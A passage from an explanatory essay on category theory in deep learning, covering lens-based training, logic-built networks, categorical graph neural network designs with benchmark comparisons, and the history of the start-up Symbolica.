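The framework doesn't cover some questions about architecture, such as which nonlinear function to use. Gavranović and colleagues accept that this choice is often important, and they believe their approach should lead to a theory of nonlinearities because it can handle blocks of several layers at once. So far, their results hold for any nonlinear function and give no reason to prefer one to another. The lens framework specifies how an optimiser such as Adam computes each update, but it doesn't predict which optimiser will find good weights. The algebra also doesn't distinguish a cell with 10 parameters from one with 10 billion, although size has a large effect on what a model can do. The thesis lists scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size and training data, among the phenomena in deep learning that are still poorly understood.

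### Promises and later work

The 2024 paper is a position paper and contains no experiments. Its final section describes what the framework might make possible, including a network that can learn only well-typed functions, meaning functions whose inputs and outputs always have the declared form. Designers could write such networks in functional programming languages and use them to generate code. Gavranović and colleagues also hypothesise that networks could learn "verifiably correct logical argument, or code". They hope eventually to specify which kinds of argument a network may use, so that regulators could check its reasoning for bias.

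These goals differ in difficulty. Types can rule out some errors, but a sorting program that returns its input unchanged still has the right type, since it takes a list and returns a list. For fairness, the paper builds on an existing technique that makes a model invariant to a protected characteristic, so that changing a person's recorded gender, for instance, would not affect the output. Other data, such as occupation, might still reveal gender. Controlling the arguments a network uses would be a much stronger guarantee, and the paper doesn't describe how to do it.

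Cruttwell and colleagues implemented the lens framework in a proof-of-concept Python library, where a standard layer is the composite of a linear map, a bias and a nonlinear function. Each piece has its own backward function, so composing the pieces also gives the gradient of the whole layer. They built the same model for recognising handwritten digits in their library and in Keras, a popular deep learning framework, and the two reached comparable accuracy. This is good evidence that the library is correct, but it doesn't show an advantage over Keras. Python also doesn't normally check types before a program runs, so the type-safe networks of the 2024 paper would need more than this library provides.

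Later mathematical work, including Mašulović's approximation theorem for coalgebras, has extended the algebra. The most direct attempt at verifiable reasoning is *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025), by Logan Nye of Carnegie Mellon University.

### Building logic into a network

Nye calls categorical deep learning "fundamentally descriptive rather than prescriptive". In his view, it characterises the architectures that satisfy a constraint but doesn't provide a procedure for constructing ones that obey logical rules. Gavranović's *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* describes its framework as "not merely descriptive, but prescriptive". By "prescriptive", Gavranović means that programmers can implement the definitions directly, while Nye means that a specification should determine an architecture. By Nye's standard the 2024 paper is partly prescriptive,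 because choosing lists or trees as the input fixes a network's control flow.

Nye replaces the group in the monad with a logical theory. The new monad turns a set of variables into the set of all formulas that use them. Its unit treats a variable as a formula, and its multiplication substitutes formulas into other formulas. An algebra for this monad is a way of evaluating formulas that respects the laws of the logic. Nye justifies the change on the grounds that logical inference is irreversible and group actions are not, but monoids can already handle irreversible operations. A better reason is that "and" takes two inputs, while monoid actions correspond to theories whose operations all take one, as an appendix to the 2024 paper shows.

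To build a network, Nye converts the logical theory into a category of operations and laws, assigns a small differentiable function to each operation, and connects these functions in the same pattern as the formula. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions are

AND(x, y) = σ(β(x + y − 1.5))

OR(x, y) = σ(β(x + y − 0.5))

NOT(x) = σ(β(1 − 2x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it switches. With β = 4, AND(1, 1) is about 0.88 instead of 1. With β = 20, the error is less than 0.0001.

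The abstract says the construction makes logical violations "mathematically impossible", but for any finite β this is only approximately true. One of De Morgan's laws states that NOT(x AND y) equals (NOT x) OR (NOT y). With x = y = 1 and β = 4, the left side is about 0.05 and the right side about 0.14. Nye's error bounds show that such differences vanish as β grows, but large values also produce steep gradients that can make training unstable. Nye suggests raising β gradually during training. He also proposes an optimisation method that keeps the weights within the set that satisfies every law exactly, which does not include the example functions at β = 4.

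Nye did not train or test a network. The paper consists of definitions, proofs, error bounds and algorithms, and leaves practical optimisation to future research. Its networks evaluate formulas that the designer supplies, which is much easier than discovering a valid argument. Its account of weight sharing also contains a mistake. The paper describes a 2-morphism from a full set of independent weights to a smaller shared set. Under its own definition, this map would have to preserve the network's behaviour for every setting of the independent weights. That is impossible because some of those settings produce behaviour that no setting of the shared weights can reproduce.

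### Does any result in AI need category theory?

Weight tying, backpropagation and recurrent networks all existed already, so a sceptic can fairly ask what category theory contributes beyond a language. Pierre R (2025), a student, raised the question in October 2025 on a chat server for category theorists, in *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*. A professor of category theory whom the student had approached about a master's thesis had asked whether any non-trivial result in AI depends on a categorical theorem, or whether researchers mainly use the subject to describe constructions more concisely. Restating something in terms of functors and natural transformations would not count.

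Nobody in the short thread named such a result. One participant suggested looking through the talks from that year's applied category theory conference. Ryan Wisnesky replied that category theory applies to any compositional system, just as group theory applies to any symmetric one. But he thought people often don't have to use it, because clever people find other ways. Database theorists, for example, had studied which classes of logic programs are closed under composition without thinking of this as category theory.

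James Deikun offered a different explanation for the lack of examples. In his view, hardly any theoretical results of any kind apply to the AI systems people actually use, which engineers develop mostly by experiment. It would then be unsurprising if no important result depended on category theory, and this would be only weak evidence about whether one could in future. His point weakens the case against category theory, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough from it.

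The mathematician John Baez questioned the emphasis on theorems. He finds that applied category theory is often most useful as part of a software environment, where the theorems may only show that the software makes sense. This is probably the best defence of Para and parametric lenses, whose main achievement is to give every component of training the same interface. Programmers can judge that interface by whether software built on it saves them work or prevents mistakes. Such software has matched Keras on handwritten digits, which is a start, but mainstream frameworks already compute gradients automatically.

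Precise definitions have helped expose at least one mistake. *Backprop as Functor*, an influential earlier paper by Fong and colleagues, treated networks that differ only by an invertible change of parameters as the same. Gavranović's *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* reports that the paper's main construction is not well defined under this convention. The construction also excludes common loss functions for no practical reason. Keeping reparameterisations as explicit 2-morphisms avoids the first problem, and separating the loss from the network avoids the second. A sceptic could reply that the mistake was in the category theory and that ordinary backpropagation had worked all along.

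Wisnesky's comparison with group theory suggests a fairer test. Group theory proved its value in deep learning by leading to networks for less familiar data, such as signals on a sphere, rather than by explaining convolutions. The 2026 paper on identifiable equivariant networks, which appeared after the thread, offers some theoretical support for category theory. In network design, some of the researchers who wrote the 2024 paper have worked on graph networks, including asynchronous ones based on cocycles, which are also examples of morphisms between lax algebras.

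## Graph networks designed from categorical structure

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads or atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, called its features, and updates them in rounds by passing messages along the edges. In each round, node u computes

x′ᵤ = φ(xᵤ, ⨁ ψ(xᵤ, xᵥ))

where v runs over the neighbours of u. The learned function ψ produces a message for each edge, the operation ⨁ (usually a sum or a maximum) merges the messages that reach u, and φ updates the node. The neighbours have no natural order, so ⨁ must give the same result in any order, which makes the whole network equivariant under permutations of the nodes.

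Unlike the 2024 position paper, several categorical papers on graph networks report experiments, which can help show whether the theory led to better designs.

### Shortest paths as message passing

Some researchers train graph networks to carry out classical algorithms, which work on inputs of any size. Neural networks often fail on inputs larger than those in their training data. According to the theory of algorithmic alignment, a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm when its parts match the algorithm's subroutines. Researchers had claimed that graph networks align with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. Dudzik and Veličković noted in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) that this claim rested on a single worked example, the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, and they looked for a general explanation.

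Bellman-Ford keeps an estimate of each town's distance from a starting point and repeatedly improves it. Suppose the current estimates are 4 km for town A, 7 km for B and 10 km for C. A road of 5 km leads from A to C, and a road of 1 km leads from B to C. The update for C has three steps:

- Pulling back copies each town's estimate onto the roads that leave it, so the road from A holds 4 and the road from B holds 7.
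- Combining adds the length of each road, which gives 4 + 5 = 9 and 7 + 1 = 8.
- Pushing forward delivers these numbers to C, which keeps the smallest of them and its own estimate: min(10, 9, 8) = 8.

Dudzik and Veličković call this pattern an integral transform and describe it with four finite sets and three functions, W ← X → Y → Z. W holds the inputs, X the arguments of the messages, Y the messages and Z the outputs. The function from X to W gives the source of each argument, so composing it with the input data performs the pullback. The function from X to Y assigns each argument to a message, and the function from Y to Z assigns each message to a receiver. Several messages can share a receiver, so pushing forward also needs a rule for combining them.

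A graph network follows the same pattern as Bellman-Ford, but it combines with a learned function instead of adding, and merges with a sum or maximum instead of a minimum. The merging rule is an algebra for a monad, as a group action is, but this monad builds unordered collections. Its laws require that merging a single value returns that value, and that merging in batches gives the same result as merging everything at once. Sums and maxima satisfy both laws. Averages fail the second, because the average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, but averaging 2 and 4 first, then the result with 9, gives 6.

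Crescenzi points out that the paper illustrates the link between the two fields without fully proving it. Dudzik and Veličković also only conjecture that the transform can be described as a polynomial functor, a standard categorical construction.

### Messages between three nodes

The same diagrams suggested a change to the network. Some algorithms, such as Floyd-Warshall, compute a value for every pair of nodes. Floyd-Warshall finds the shortest distance between every pair of towns by checking whether a detour through a third town would be shorter. Engineers often handle such tasks with a network that uses each message twice, once to update the receiving node and once to update the edge. The last function in the diagram would then have to send one message to two places, but a function can send each input to only one.

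Dudzik and Veličković acknowledge that a programmer can simply copy the message, but they took the mismatch as a sign of poor alignment and designed a network that fits the diagram. The network computes an additional message for every triple of nodes and merges these messages over the third node to update each edge.

They compared the two designs on the CLRS benchmark, a collection of thirty textbook algorithms with test inputs much larger than the training inputs. The scores below are average percentages on these larger inputs.

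| Test | Messages between pairs | Messages between triples |
|---|---|---|
| Six algorithms, smaller networks | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| Six algorithms, larger networks | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Algorithms that reason about edges, stronger base network | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Other algorithms, stronger base network | 35.4 | 36.3 |

The pattern supports the theory, since the stronger network gained most on the tasks the change was designed for. The smaller triple network also beat the larger pair network on average, so the gain does not come only from wider layers. But the scores were still low. Insertion sort rose from 15.4% to 24.7%, and Floyd-Warshall, the algorithm that best fits the design, rose only from 7.5% to 9.0%. Triples also take more computation, since a fully connected graph with 64 nodes has 4,096 ordered pairs and 262,144 ordered triples.

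Later systems adopted the idea. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the best average score on the benchmark by more than 20 percentage points. Their network, Triplet-GMPNN, took its triple messages from Dudzik and Veličković, according to *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024). Dudzik and Veličković also coauthored the 2022 paper. The improvement came from many changes at once, including more varied training data and a special output layer for sorting. Jung and Ahn (2023), in *Triplet Edge Attention for Algorithmic Reasoning*, credited the network's success to reasoning over triples and built an attention-based successor.

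This is a new architecture by the standard of the first section, and researchers outside the original team have built on it. It is less clear whether the design needed category theory. The diagram led the team to triples, but the Floyd-Warshall update already involves three nodes, so an engineer could have taken the design directly from the algorithm.

### When messages can arrive separately

In an ordinary graph network, every node sends messages in every round. In Bellman-Ford, most towns have no new distance to send in most rounds, so a network that imitates it must learn to leave their features unchanged, which is surprisingly difficult. Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, therefore asked when a network would give the same answer if its nodes handled messages separately instead of all together. They still run the network in synchronised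 rounds but design it so that the timing would not affect the answer.

The main example is addition with carrying. A node stores one decimal digit s. When it receives a message m, it adds m to s and passes on the carry, written δₘ(s). Suppose the digit is 7 and the messages are 5 and 8. Adding 5 gives 12, so the digit becomes 2 and the carry is 1. Adding 8 then gives 10, so the digit becomes 0 and the carry is again 1. If the node instead merges the messages into 13 before adding, it gets 20, so the digit becomes 0 and the carry is 2. Both methods give the same final digit and the same total carry.

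In general, let m · s be the new state after message m. The condition is

δₙₘ(s) = δₙ(m · s) + δₘ(s)

together with the requirement that an empty message produces no output. Mathematicians call a function with these properties a 1-cocycle. Dudzik and colleagues prove that a node's output is independent of how its incoming messages are grouped if and only if δ is a 1-cocycle. For the messages to arrive in any order as well, the operation that merges them must be commutative, as addition is.

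Most graph networks have no separate carry. A node sends its whole state to its neighbours, whatever has changed. If the node also updates its state with the operation that merges messages, the cocycle condition holds exactly when that operation is idempotent, meaning that merging a value with itself changes nothing. The maximum is idempotent, since max(3, 3) = 3, but the sum isn't. This leads to the layer

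x′ᵤ = max(xᵤ, max ψ(xᵤ, xᵥ))

where the inner maximum runs over the neighbours. The layer is almost identical to PathGNN, which another team had published in 2020, so here the theory explains an existing design.

For a network to compute messages before the sender has finished updating, the theory requires ψ to give the same result whether it acts before or after merging. Adding the length of a road satisfies this condition, because min(4, 7) + 5 and min(4 + 5, 7 + 5) are both 9. An ordinary linear layer generally doesn't. For example, multiplying by −1 after taking the maximum of 2 and 3 gives −3, but multiplying before taking the maximum gives −2.

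Dudzik and colleagues satisfy the condition by replacing multiplication with addition, and addition with the maximum, in the layer's matrix multiplication. A maximum passes the training signal only to the largest input, which slows learning, so in practice they use the smooth function log(eˣ + eʸ). For inputs of 3 and 1, it returns about 3.13 instead of 3. Because of this smoothing, the trained layer satisfies the condition only approximately.

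The paper compared three networks on the thirty CLRS tasks: one with sums, one with maxima, and one with maxima and the new message function. The overall ranking followed the theory, with the new function first and the sums last. On some sequential algorithms, such as depth-first search, the new function improved the results or made them vary less between training runs. The paper gives the scores in a chart without a table, so the size of the average gain is hard to judge.

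The comparison between the last two networks is more informative, because researchers already knew that taking maxima helps with algorithms. But the new network had an advantage in that comparison, since the team could choose for each task whether to give it an extra linear layer. The team also left out triple messages to isolate the effect of the theory, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new layer would improve the strongest systems.

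The message function is a modest new design, and the theorem behind it is exact. Most of the mathematics concerns monoids, which are categories with one object, and cocycles, which come from group theory. An algebraist could have found the condition without a wider categorical framework.

### Carrying and language models

Andrew Dudzik and Petar Veličković of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote this work, explained its motivation for a broader audience in *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory*, a December 2025 episode of the interview programme Machine Learning Street Talk. Dudzik begins by claiming that "language models cannot do addition". He says a chatbot can add a row of eights to a row of ones ending in a two, as in 8888 + 1112 = 10000, because it recognises the trick. But if one of the eights becomes a seven, as in 8788 + 1112 = 9900, the carry has to stop partway,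 and he says the chatbot fails.

Dudzik explains carrying with a wheel that shows the digits 0 to 9. Counting to 100 requires a second wheel that turns by one whenever the first passes from 9 to 0. A graph network normally sends a node's whole state, but the digit 0 doesn't show whether the wheel has just turned. Sending both the old and new digits isn't enough either, because a move from 9 to 0 could come from adding 1 (which carries 1), adding 11 (which carries 2) or subtracting 9 (which carries nothing).

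This is easy to program with whole numbers, but Dudzik argues that it is hard to reproduce with the continuous functions that neural networks learn. The simplest continuous example he knows is the Hopf fibration, which divides a three-dimensional sphere (the surface of a ball in four-dimensional space) into circles, one for each point of an ordinary sphere. The three-dimensional sphere is not just the product of the circle and the ordinary sphere, just as counting to 100 differs from running two separate ten-digit wheels, which would both return to zero after ten steps.

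The argument identifies a real gap in standard graph networks, but it doesn't establish that language models can't add. Dudzik gives no model versions, number lengths or error rates, and his claim is out of date as a description of AI systems in late 2026. The leading models work through problems in steps and can write and run a program that adds numbers of any length exactly. Even without a program, a model adding 8788 + 1112 can write down a carry of 1 after each of the first two columns from the right and none after the third, so the text stores the carries that the wheels would have to pass on.

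Taco Cohen, who helped to develop geometric deep learning, takes a similar view in the interview. He suggests that a properly taught language model can learn the procedure for addition and still make occasional slips, much as people do. Dudzik and Veličković accept that tools help, but they argue for changing the architecture because calling a tool for every small calculation is inefficient, and a tool is useless if the model gives it the wrong inputs. Their argument is reasonable, but it needs a trained network to support it. The 2023 experiments don't provide one, because they never gave nodes a separate carry, which Dudzik and colleagues left to later work.

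### Sheaves put linear maps on the edges

Algorithmic tasks have known correct steps, but many other graph problems involve labelling nodes, such as finding the fraudulent accounts in a payment network. Repeated averaging over neighbours tends to make connected nodes alike. This can help when neighbours usually share a label, but fraudsters mostly trade with honest customers. Researchers call a graph heterophilic when connected nodes tend to have different labels. A related problem, oversmoothing, occurs when a graph network has so many layers that the features of different nodes become almost the same.

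Sheaf neural networks address both problems by transforming features as they cross an edge. A graph can be viewed as a category whose objects are its nodes and edges, with a morphism from each node to every edge that touches it. A cellular sheaf is a functor from this category to the category of vector spaces and linear maps. It assigns a vector space to each node and edge, and a linear map, called a restriction map, from each node's space to the space of every edge that touches it.

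In this case the functor laws impose no restriction, because every non-identity morphism runs from a node to an edge, so no two of them can be composed. Choosing a sheaf on a graph means choosing the spaces and one matrix for each end of each edge.

Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, borrow an interpretation from models of opinion. Each node has a private opinion, and the restriction map determines how the node expresses it in conversation with a neighbour. If nodes v and u share an edge, with features xᵥ and xᵤ and restriction maps Fᵥ and Fᵤ, the edge contributes the following disagreement at v:

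Fᵥᵀ(Fᵥxᵥ − Fᵤxᵤ)

Here ᵀ is the transpose, which has no effect on single numbers. Summing these terms over each node's edges gives an operator called the sheaf Laplacian. Diffusion repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the disagreement from each node.

Suppose a single edge joins a customer with feature 3 to a fraudster with feature −2. If both restriction maps are 1, this is ordinary diffusion. The disagreement is 5 at the customer and −5 at the fraudster, and subtracting half of it changes both features to 0.5, so the two accounts become indistinguishable. If the fraudster's map is −1 instead, the disagreement is 3 − 2 = 1 at the customer and −1 × (2 − 3) = 1 at the fraudster. Subtracting half gives features of 2.5 and −2.5. These agree fully on the edge, because the restriction maps send both to 2.5, but the features themselves still have opposite signs.

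Bodnar and colleagues prove that this works in general for two classes. With one number per node and the same map at both ends of each edge, diffusion can't separate two equally large classes if every edge joins one class to the other. With different maps at the two ends, some sheaf can separate the classes in any connected graph. One number per node is never enough for three or more classes, but diagonal matrices suffice if each node has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. These results all describe diffusion that runs forever, and Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that networks with few layers can still do well on heterophilic graphs. They also note that engineers were already using negative weights on edges, a choice that the theory explains and extends to matrices.

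The right sheaf is not known in advance, so neural sheaf diffusion learns a function that computes each edge's restriction maps from the features at its two ends. It recomputes the maps at every layer. In a synthetic test where edges joined only nodes of different classes, the trained model's two maps had opposite signs on every edge, as the theory predicted.

The main experiments used nine real-world graphs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the six where neighbouring nodes usually have different labels. The last column is for a plain network that ignores the edges.

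| Graph | Best sheaf model | Best other model | Basic graph network (GCN) | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 86.0 | 84.9 | 55.1 | 80.8 |
| Wisconsin | 89.4 | 87.7 | 51.8 | 85.3 |
| Film | 37.8 | 37.5 | 27.3 | 36.5 |
| Squirrel | 56.3 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 28.8 |
| Chameleon | 68.7 | 71.1 | 64.8 | 46.2 |
| Cornell | 86.5 | 85.7 | 60.5 | 81.9 |

The sheaf models came first on five of the six graphs, often far ahead of a basic graph network. Their lead over the best rival was always less than two percentage points, and on Texas and Cornell the results varied by about five to seven points between splits of the data. On four of the graphs, a network with no access to the edges came within about five points of the sheaf models.

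### Does the sheaf earn its cost?

The benchmark was flawed. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) found that more than half of the nodes in Squirrel and Chameleon, which represent Wikipedia articles, were duplicates. Copies of the same node appeared in both training and test data, so a model could find some answers by matching neighbourhoods. One standard network scored 51.7% on the duplicates in Squirrel and 34.7% on the other nodes. The Texas dataset had 183 nodes, and one of its classes contained a single node.

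Removing the duplicates changed the ranking of models considerably. The retest didn't include neural sheaf diffusion, so it doesn't measure how much that model had gained from the leak. Platonov and colleagues also collected new heterophilic graphs, on which standard networks almost always beat the specialised ones. The simple technique of keeping a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours consistently helped.

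*Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (Fiorini, Coppola and Liò, 2026) is the most thorough test of sheaf networks so far. Earlier studies mostly trained and tested on the same graph, but this one uses 14 datasets that require predictions about unseen graphs, such as new molecules. It places sheaf layers in a 2025 training recipe that includes normalisation, residual connections and edge features. With that recipe, classic graph networks had matched models that need much more computation.

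After 1,890 screening runs, they trained the best designs fully. The sheaf networks didn't match the strongest published baseline on any dataset. On PATTERN, where all the models perform similarly, the best sheaf network reached 86.8%, against 87.2% for the baseline. On ZINC, a set of molecules, its average error was 0.088, against 0.057 for the baseline.

In the screening runs, the components around the sheaf layer explained 26.7% of the variation in scores, and all the choices about the sheaf together explained 21.1%. Giving each node more dimensions helped on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the gain was no larger where information had to travel far, so the additional dimensions seem to act as general capacity. Using a single sheaf design and tuning only the surrounding components for each dataset worked almost as well as choosing the best sheaf design every time.

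The protocol may have been somewhat unfair to sheaf models, because it was developed for other networks. On one dataset, its normalisation method caused the sheaf models to fail almost completely on validation data, but Fiorini and colleagues kept the method so that the comparison would be fair. They see room for improvement mainly in the components around the sheaf.

Other work in 2026 gives a mixed picture:

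- *Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) found that its largest gains came from replacing the sheaf Laplacian, which measures differences between neighbours, with an operator that adds up their transformed features. Diagonal restriction maps were enough for strong performance. Fiorini and colleagues found that unrestricted matrices did best, while the 2022 paper had favoured orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths.
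- *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that three sheaf models performed robustly across five of the graphs that Platonov and colleagues had collected. All three used a standard graph network, GraphSAGE, to learn their restriction maps, so part of their strength may come from that network.

Sheaves also make each layer slower. If each node has four dimensions and the total number of features stays fixed, the main computation per edge is about 16 times larger with unrestricted maps than in a basic graph network, and about four times larger with diagonal maps. *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026), a software library, makes the models easier to run by implementing fifteen families of sheaf networks as ordinary message passing, so a program never has to build the large matrix of the sheaf Laplacian.

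On current evidence, a sheaf is worth using only in some settings, and a designer would usually do better to improve the rest of the network first. *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) points out that the theory covers what a sheaf network can represent but not which sheaf it will learn in training, which may be one reason.

Neural sheaf diffusion is a new architecture supported by theorems that use linear algebra and ideas from topology. Bodnar and colleagues mention the definition of a sheaf as a functor only near the end of the paper, as a possible route to sheaves with other kinds of data, such as lattices. Someone could have put a learned matrix at each end of every edge without knowing about functors, though sheaf theory gave a reason to do so and predicted what the matrices would achieve.

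### Layers that depend on the shape of the graph

*Natural Graph Networks* (2020), by de Haan, Cohen and Welling, uses category theory more directly. A standard equivariant graph network applies the same map to every graph with a given number of nodes. De Haan and colleagues observed that this is stricter than necessary, because a network only has to treat two graphs alike if one is a relabelled copy of the other.

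They express this with a category whose objects are graphs and whose morphisms are relabellings, or isomorphisms. A functor assigns a space of features to each graph, and a layer is a natural transformation between two such functors. It consists of a map K_G for each graph G, and the naturality law becomes

ρ′(φ) ∘ K_G = K_H ∘ ρ(φ)

Here φ is an isomorphism from G to H, and ρ and ρ′ describe how it rearranges the features before and after the layer.

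Two three-node graphs show how natural layers differ from ordinary equivariant layers. In a triangle, every relabelling of the nodes preserves the edges, so a linear layer with one feature per node has two independent weights, one for a node's own value and one for the values of the other two. In a chain a–b–c, the only relabelling that preserves the edges swaps a and c, which leaves five independent weights. An ordinary equivariant layer has to use the same two weights for both graphs, while a natural layer can use two for the triangle and five separate ones for the chain.

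This freedom would be of little use if every large graph required new weights, so the paper also defines a local version that applies the condition to small neighbourhoods and scales as well as ordinary message passing. On a regular grid, the construction gives convolutional networks. *Subgraph Permutation Equivariant Networks* (2021) also describes the need to process an entire graph at once as a limit on scale.

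De Haan and colleagues required naturality, a weaker condition than equivariance, and so obtained a larger class of networks. This is probably the clearest case in which a categorical definition contributed to the design. Still, the rule that relabelled copies must receive the same treatment can be stated in plain language. The survey *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) observes that many researchers on equivariance skip categories and derive the properties they need directly.

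Later papers replace the category of graphs with other categories. Maruyama's *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* gives universal approximation theorems for layers of this kind, and Maruyama has also written about using such layers to recognise human activities.

*Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) uses groupoids, which are categories whose morphisms are all reversible, to handle the borders of images and other bounded regions. Shifting a photograph pushes part of it out of the frame, so a shift is only a partial symmetry. A group cannot describe this because each of its elements must act on the whole image. A groupoid can relate the points that stay inside the frame and allow a layer to treat the border differently from the interior. The paper works out every linear layer that respects such a partial symmetry, and argues that this does more than rephrase group equivariance.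 It tests training only in a synthetic experiment, and whether nonlinear networks of this type can approximate every suitable function is an open problem.

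## Symbolica, a company built on categorical deep learning

Symbolica, a start-up that employed the 2024 position paper's first two authors, tried to turn categorical deep learning into a business and raised $33 million in total. It has made much less of its work public than the researchers who designed the categorical graph networks, who published both their designs and their test scores. Symbolica has released software for building AI agents that runs on other companies' language models, but not the categorical architecture it says it is developing.

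### From hypergraphs to categories

George Morgan founded Symbolica in 2022 after four years at Tesla, where he became a senior engineer on the Autopilot driving system. He had come to believe that Tesla relied too much on larger models and more data, and too little on architecture design, as Goldman reported in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* (2024). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave him $2 million in 2023.

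Goldman describes this seed money as a test of whether category theory could help AI models to reason. But Symbolica's Gavranović and Paul Lessard, who led research at the company, wrote in April 2024 that the seed round was for work on symbolic reasoning, and that the original plan was to use hypergraph rewriting. They wrote this in the comments under Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), a post on the n-Category Café, a group blog about category theory. A job advertisement from July 2023, Morgan's *Symbolic Machine Learning Startup Hiring Researchers* (2023), supports their account. It describes a laboratory that is building an alternative to neural networks with hypergraph rewriting, and doesn't mention category theory.

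A hypergraph is a graph in which an edge can join any number of nodes, not just two. A hypergraph can represent a formula such as x + 0 with one edge for the addition, joined to both inputs and the result. A rewriting rule replaces one pattern with another, such as x + 0 with x. A system built this way changes its knowledge in discrete steps, whereas a neural network makes many small adjustments to its weights.

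Gavranović and Lessard say that this approach proved unviable. Symbolica began turning to categorical deep learning in late 2023, just after Gavranović finished his thesis, and reorganised much of its research around the subject. The position paper with Google DeepMind followed within months.

### The $31 million round

On 9 April 2024, Symbolica announced that it had raised a further $31 million in a round led by Khosla's firm. Tong's *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI* reports that General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures also took part. Some reports gave the sum as $33 million, which includes the seed money, according to VentureBeat. The company had 16 employees at the time.

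Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" and that he was exceedingly confident it would work. He told Tong that the first product would be a coding assistant, to launch in early 2025 at the earliest. In *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (2024), Albergotti reported that the longer-term plan was to sell architectures. Customers would state their constraints, Symbolica would build an architecture that met them, and the customers would use it to train small, specialised models. Albergotti acknowledged not having seen the technology.

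The position paper supports only part of this plan. Choosing lists as the input determines a network's control flow but not its recurrent cell, and a customer's constraints might not take the form of an algebra.

Morgan also told VentureBeat that anyone who can describe an architecture can describe what it is learning, which he called "a one-way ticket to interpretability". This doesn't follow. In the two-pixel example, equivariance requires the layer's matrix to have rows (a, b) and (b, a). Training might produce a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, or a = b = 0.5, which replaces each pixel with the average of the two. Both layers have the same architecture, so someone who can describe it still wouldn't know which layer training had produced.

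The investment is not evidence for the theory either. Khosla told Goldman that he didn't understand the position paper, but that an idea is important when "really smart people" gravitate to it. Goldman describes the investment as a bet on Morgan. Gavranović and Lessard say that a second project also helped persuade investors. Symbolica's engineers had made progress on a model that, unlike GPT-style models, handles text without generating it one piece at a time. The two researchers describe that work as independent of the categorical research.

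### Category theorists' questions

Baez's post advertised six jobs at the company. He wrote that some category theorists were worried about hype, but that he was more worried about what would happen if the technology worked. A commenter mocked the idea that anything could "scale to infinity" and suggested that a company setting out to hire the best people in a field doesn't know what its project is. Khosla had said that Morgan "delivered" on the seed money, and Baez clarified that this meant a written plan for using category theory in AI.

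Gavranović gave a technical defence based on sample complexity, the number of examples a network needs to learn a task. He cited research in which transformers learned the right equivariance for some group actions but failed on structured recursion, which includes folds over lists. On a chat server for category theorists, he added that a transformer might learn a recursive procedure for 10 or perhaps 20 steps and then fail. In the soil example, such a model might handle three weeks of rainfall but fail on three months.

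That is a good reason to build recursion into an architecture, but recurrent networks already have it, and this reason doesn't show that category theory will lead to a better design. As with addition, leading language models can also avoid the problem by writing and running a program.

On the same server, one member feared that technology hype would leave category theory stranded. Gavranović said the concern was justified and that he was trying to keep the company grounded. Another member asked whether the money would pay to train a model based on Para. Gavranović replied that it would pay for the research programme, staff and computing power.

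Symbolica hired category theorists, including Neil Ghani and Dominic Verity. Verity, a professor at Macquarie University in Australia, became its "Director of Symbolics". In May 2024 he circulated *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica*, a call for experts in those three fields to work from London or remotely from Australia and nearby time zones. The recruits would develop the theory and apply it to writing code and proving theorems.

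### The break with the theorists

The only detailed public account of what happened next is by Baez, who did not work at the company. Baez (2025) writes in *Category Theorists in AI* that Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. According to Baez, the disagreements continued until Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one of them summarily removed from his office, while another resigned. Baez presents the story as a warning that the person who receives an investment can fire the people whose idea attracted it.

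Baez doesn't name the people who left or say how he learned of the events. He says nondisclosure agreements prevent those involved from discussing them publicly. Symbolica does not appear to have published its own account, and nobody replied on its behalf in the comments under his post. Lessard stayed until October 2025, so not everyone left at once.

If Baez is right, the dispute was at least partly about which mathematics to use. The two approaches are still close, because a computer can store a string diagram as a hypergraph, with the boxes as edges and the wires as nodes. The practical disagreement between the two sides is not public.

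### The unreleased architecture

Symbolica still describes itself as a laboratory that applies category theory and type theory to reasoning. According to its research page, it is designing a general engine for program synthesis, the task of producing a program from a specification or examples of what it should do. The engine is meant to run on a proprietary categorical architecture rather than a large language model.

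According to the page, every program the system generates will be provably correct, and the model will run programs as part of its computation instead of passing them to a separate tool. The page also claims that the system will propose, test and check a plan within a single representation, so that feedback from each step can improve the others.

Many researchers would share these goals, and the page gives no equations, model size, training data or test scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the architecture uses the algebras of the position paper, Morgan's hypergraphs or something else. The company's home page is inconsistent about how far the work has come. Symbolica says there that its models provide guarantees about their behaviour "under all conditions", but also that a general reasoning engine will need several fundamental breakthroughs. The company is more candid on its research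 page, where it says that it has not solved general program synthesis and that success is not guaranteed.

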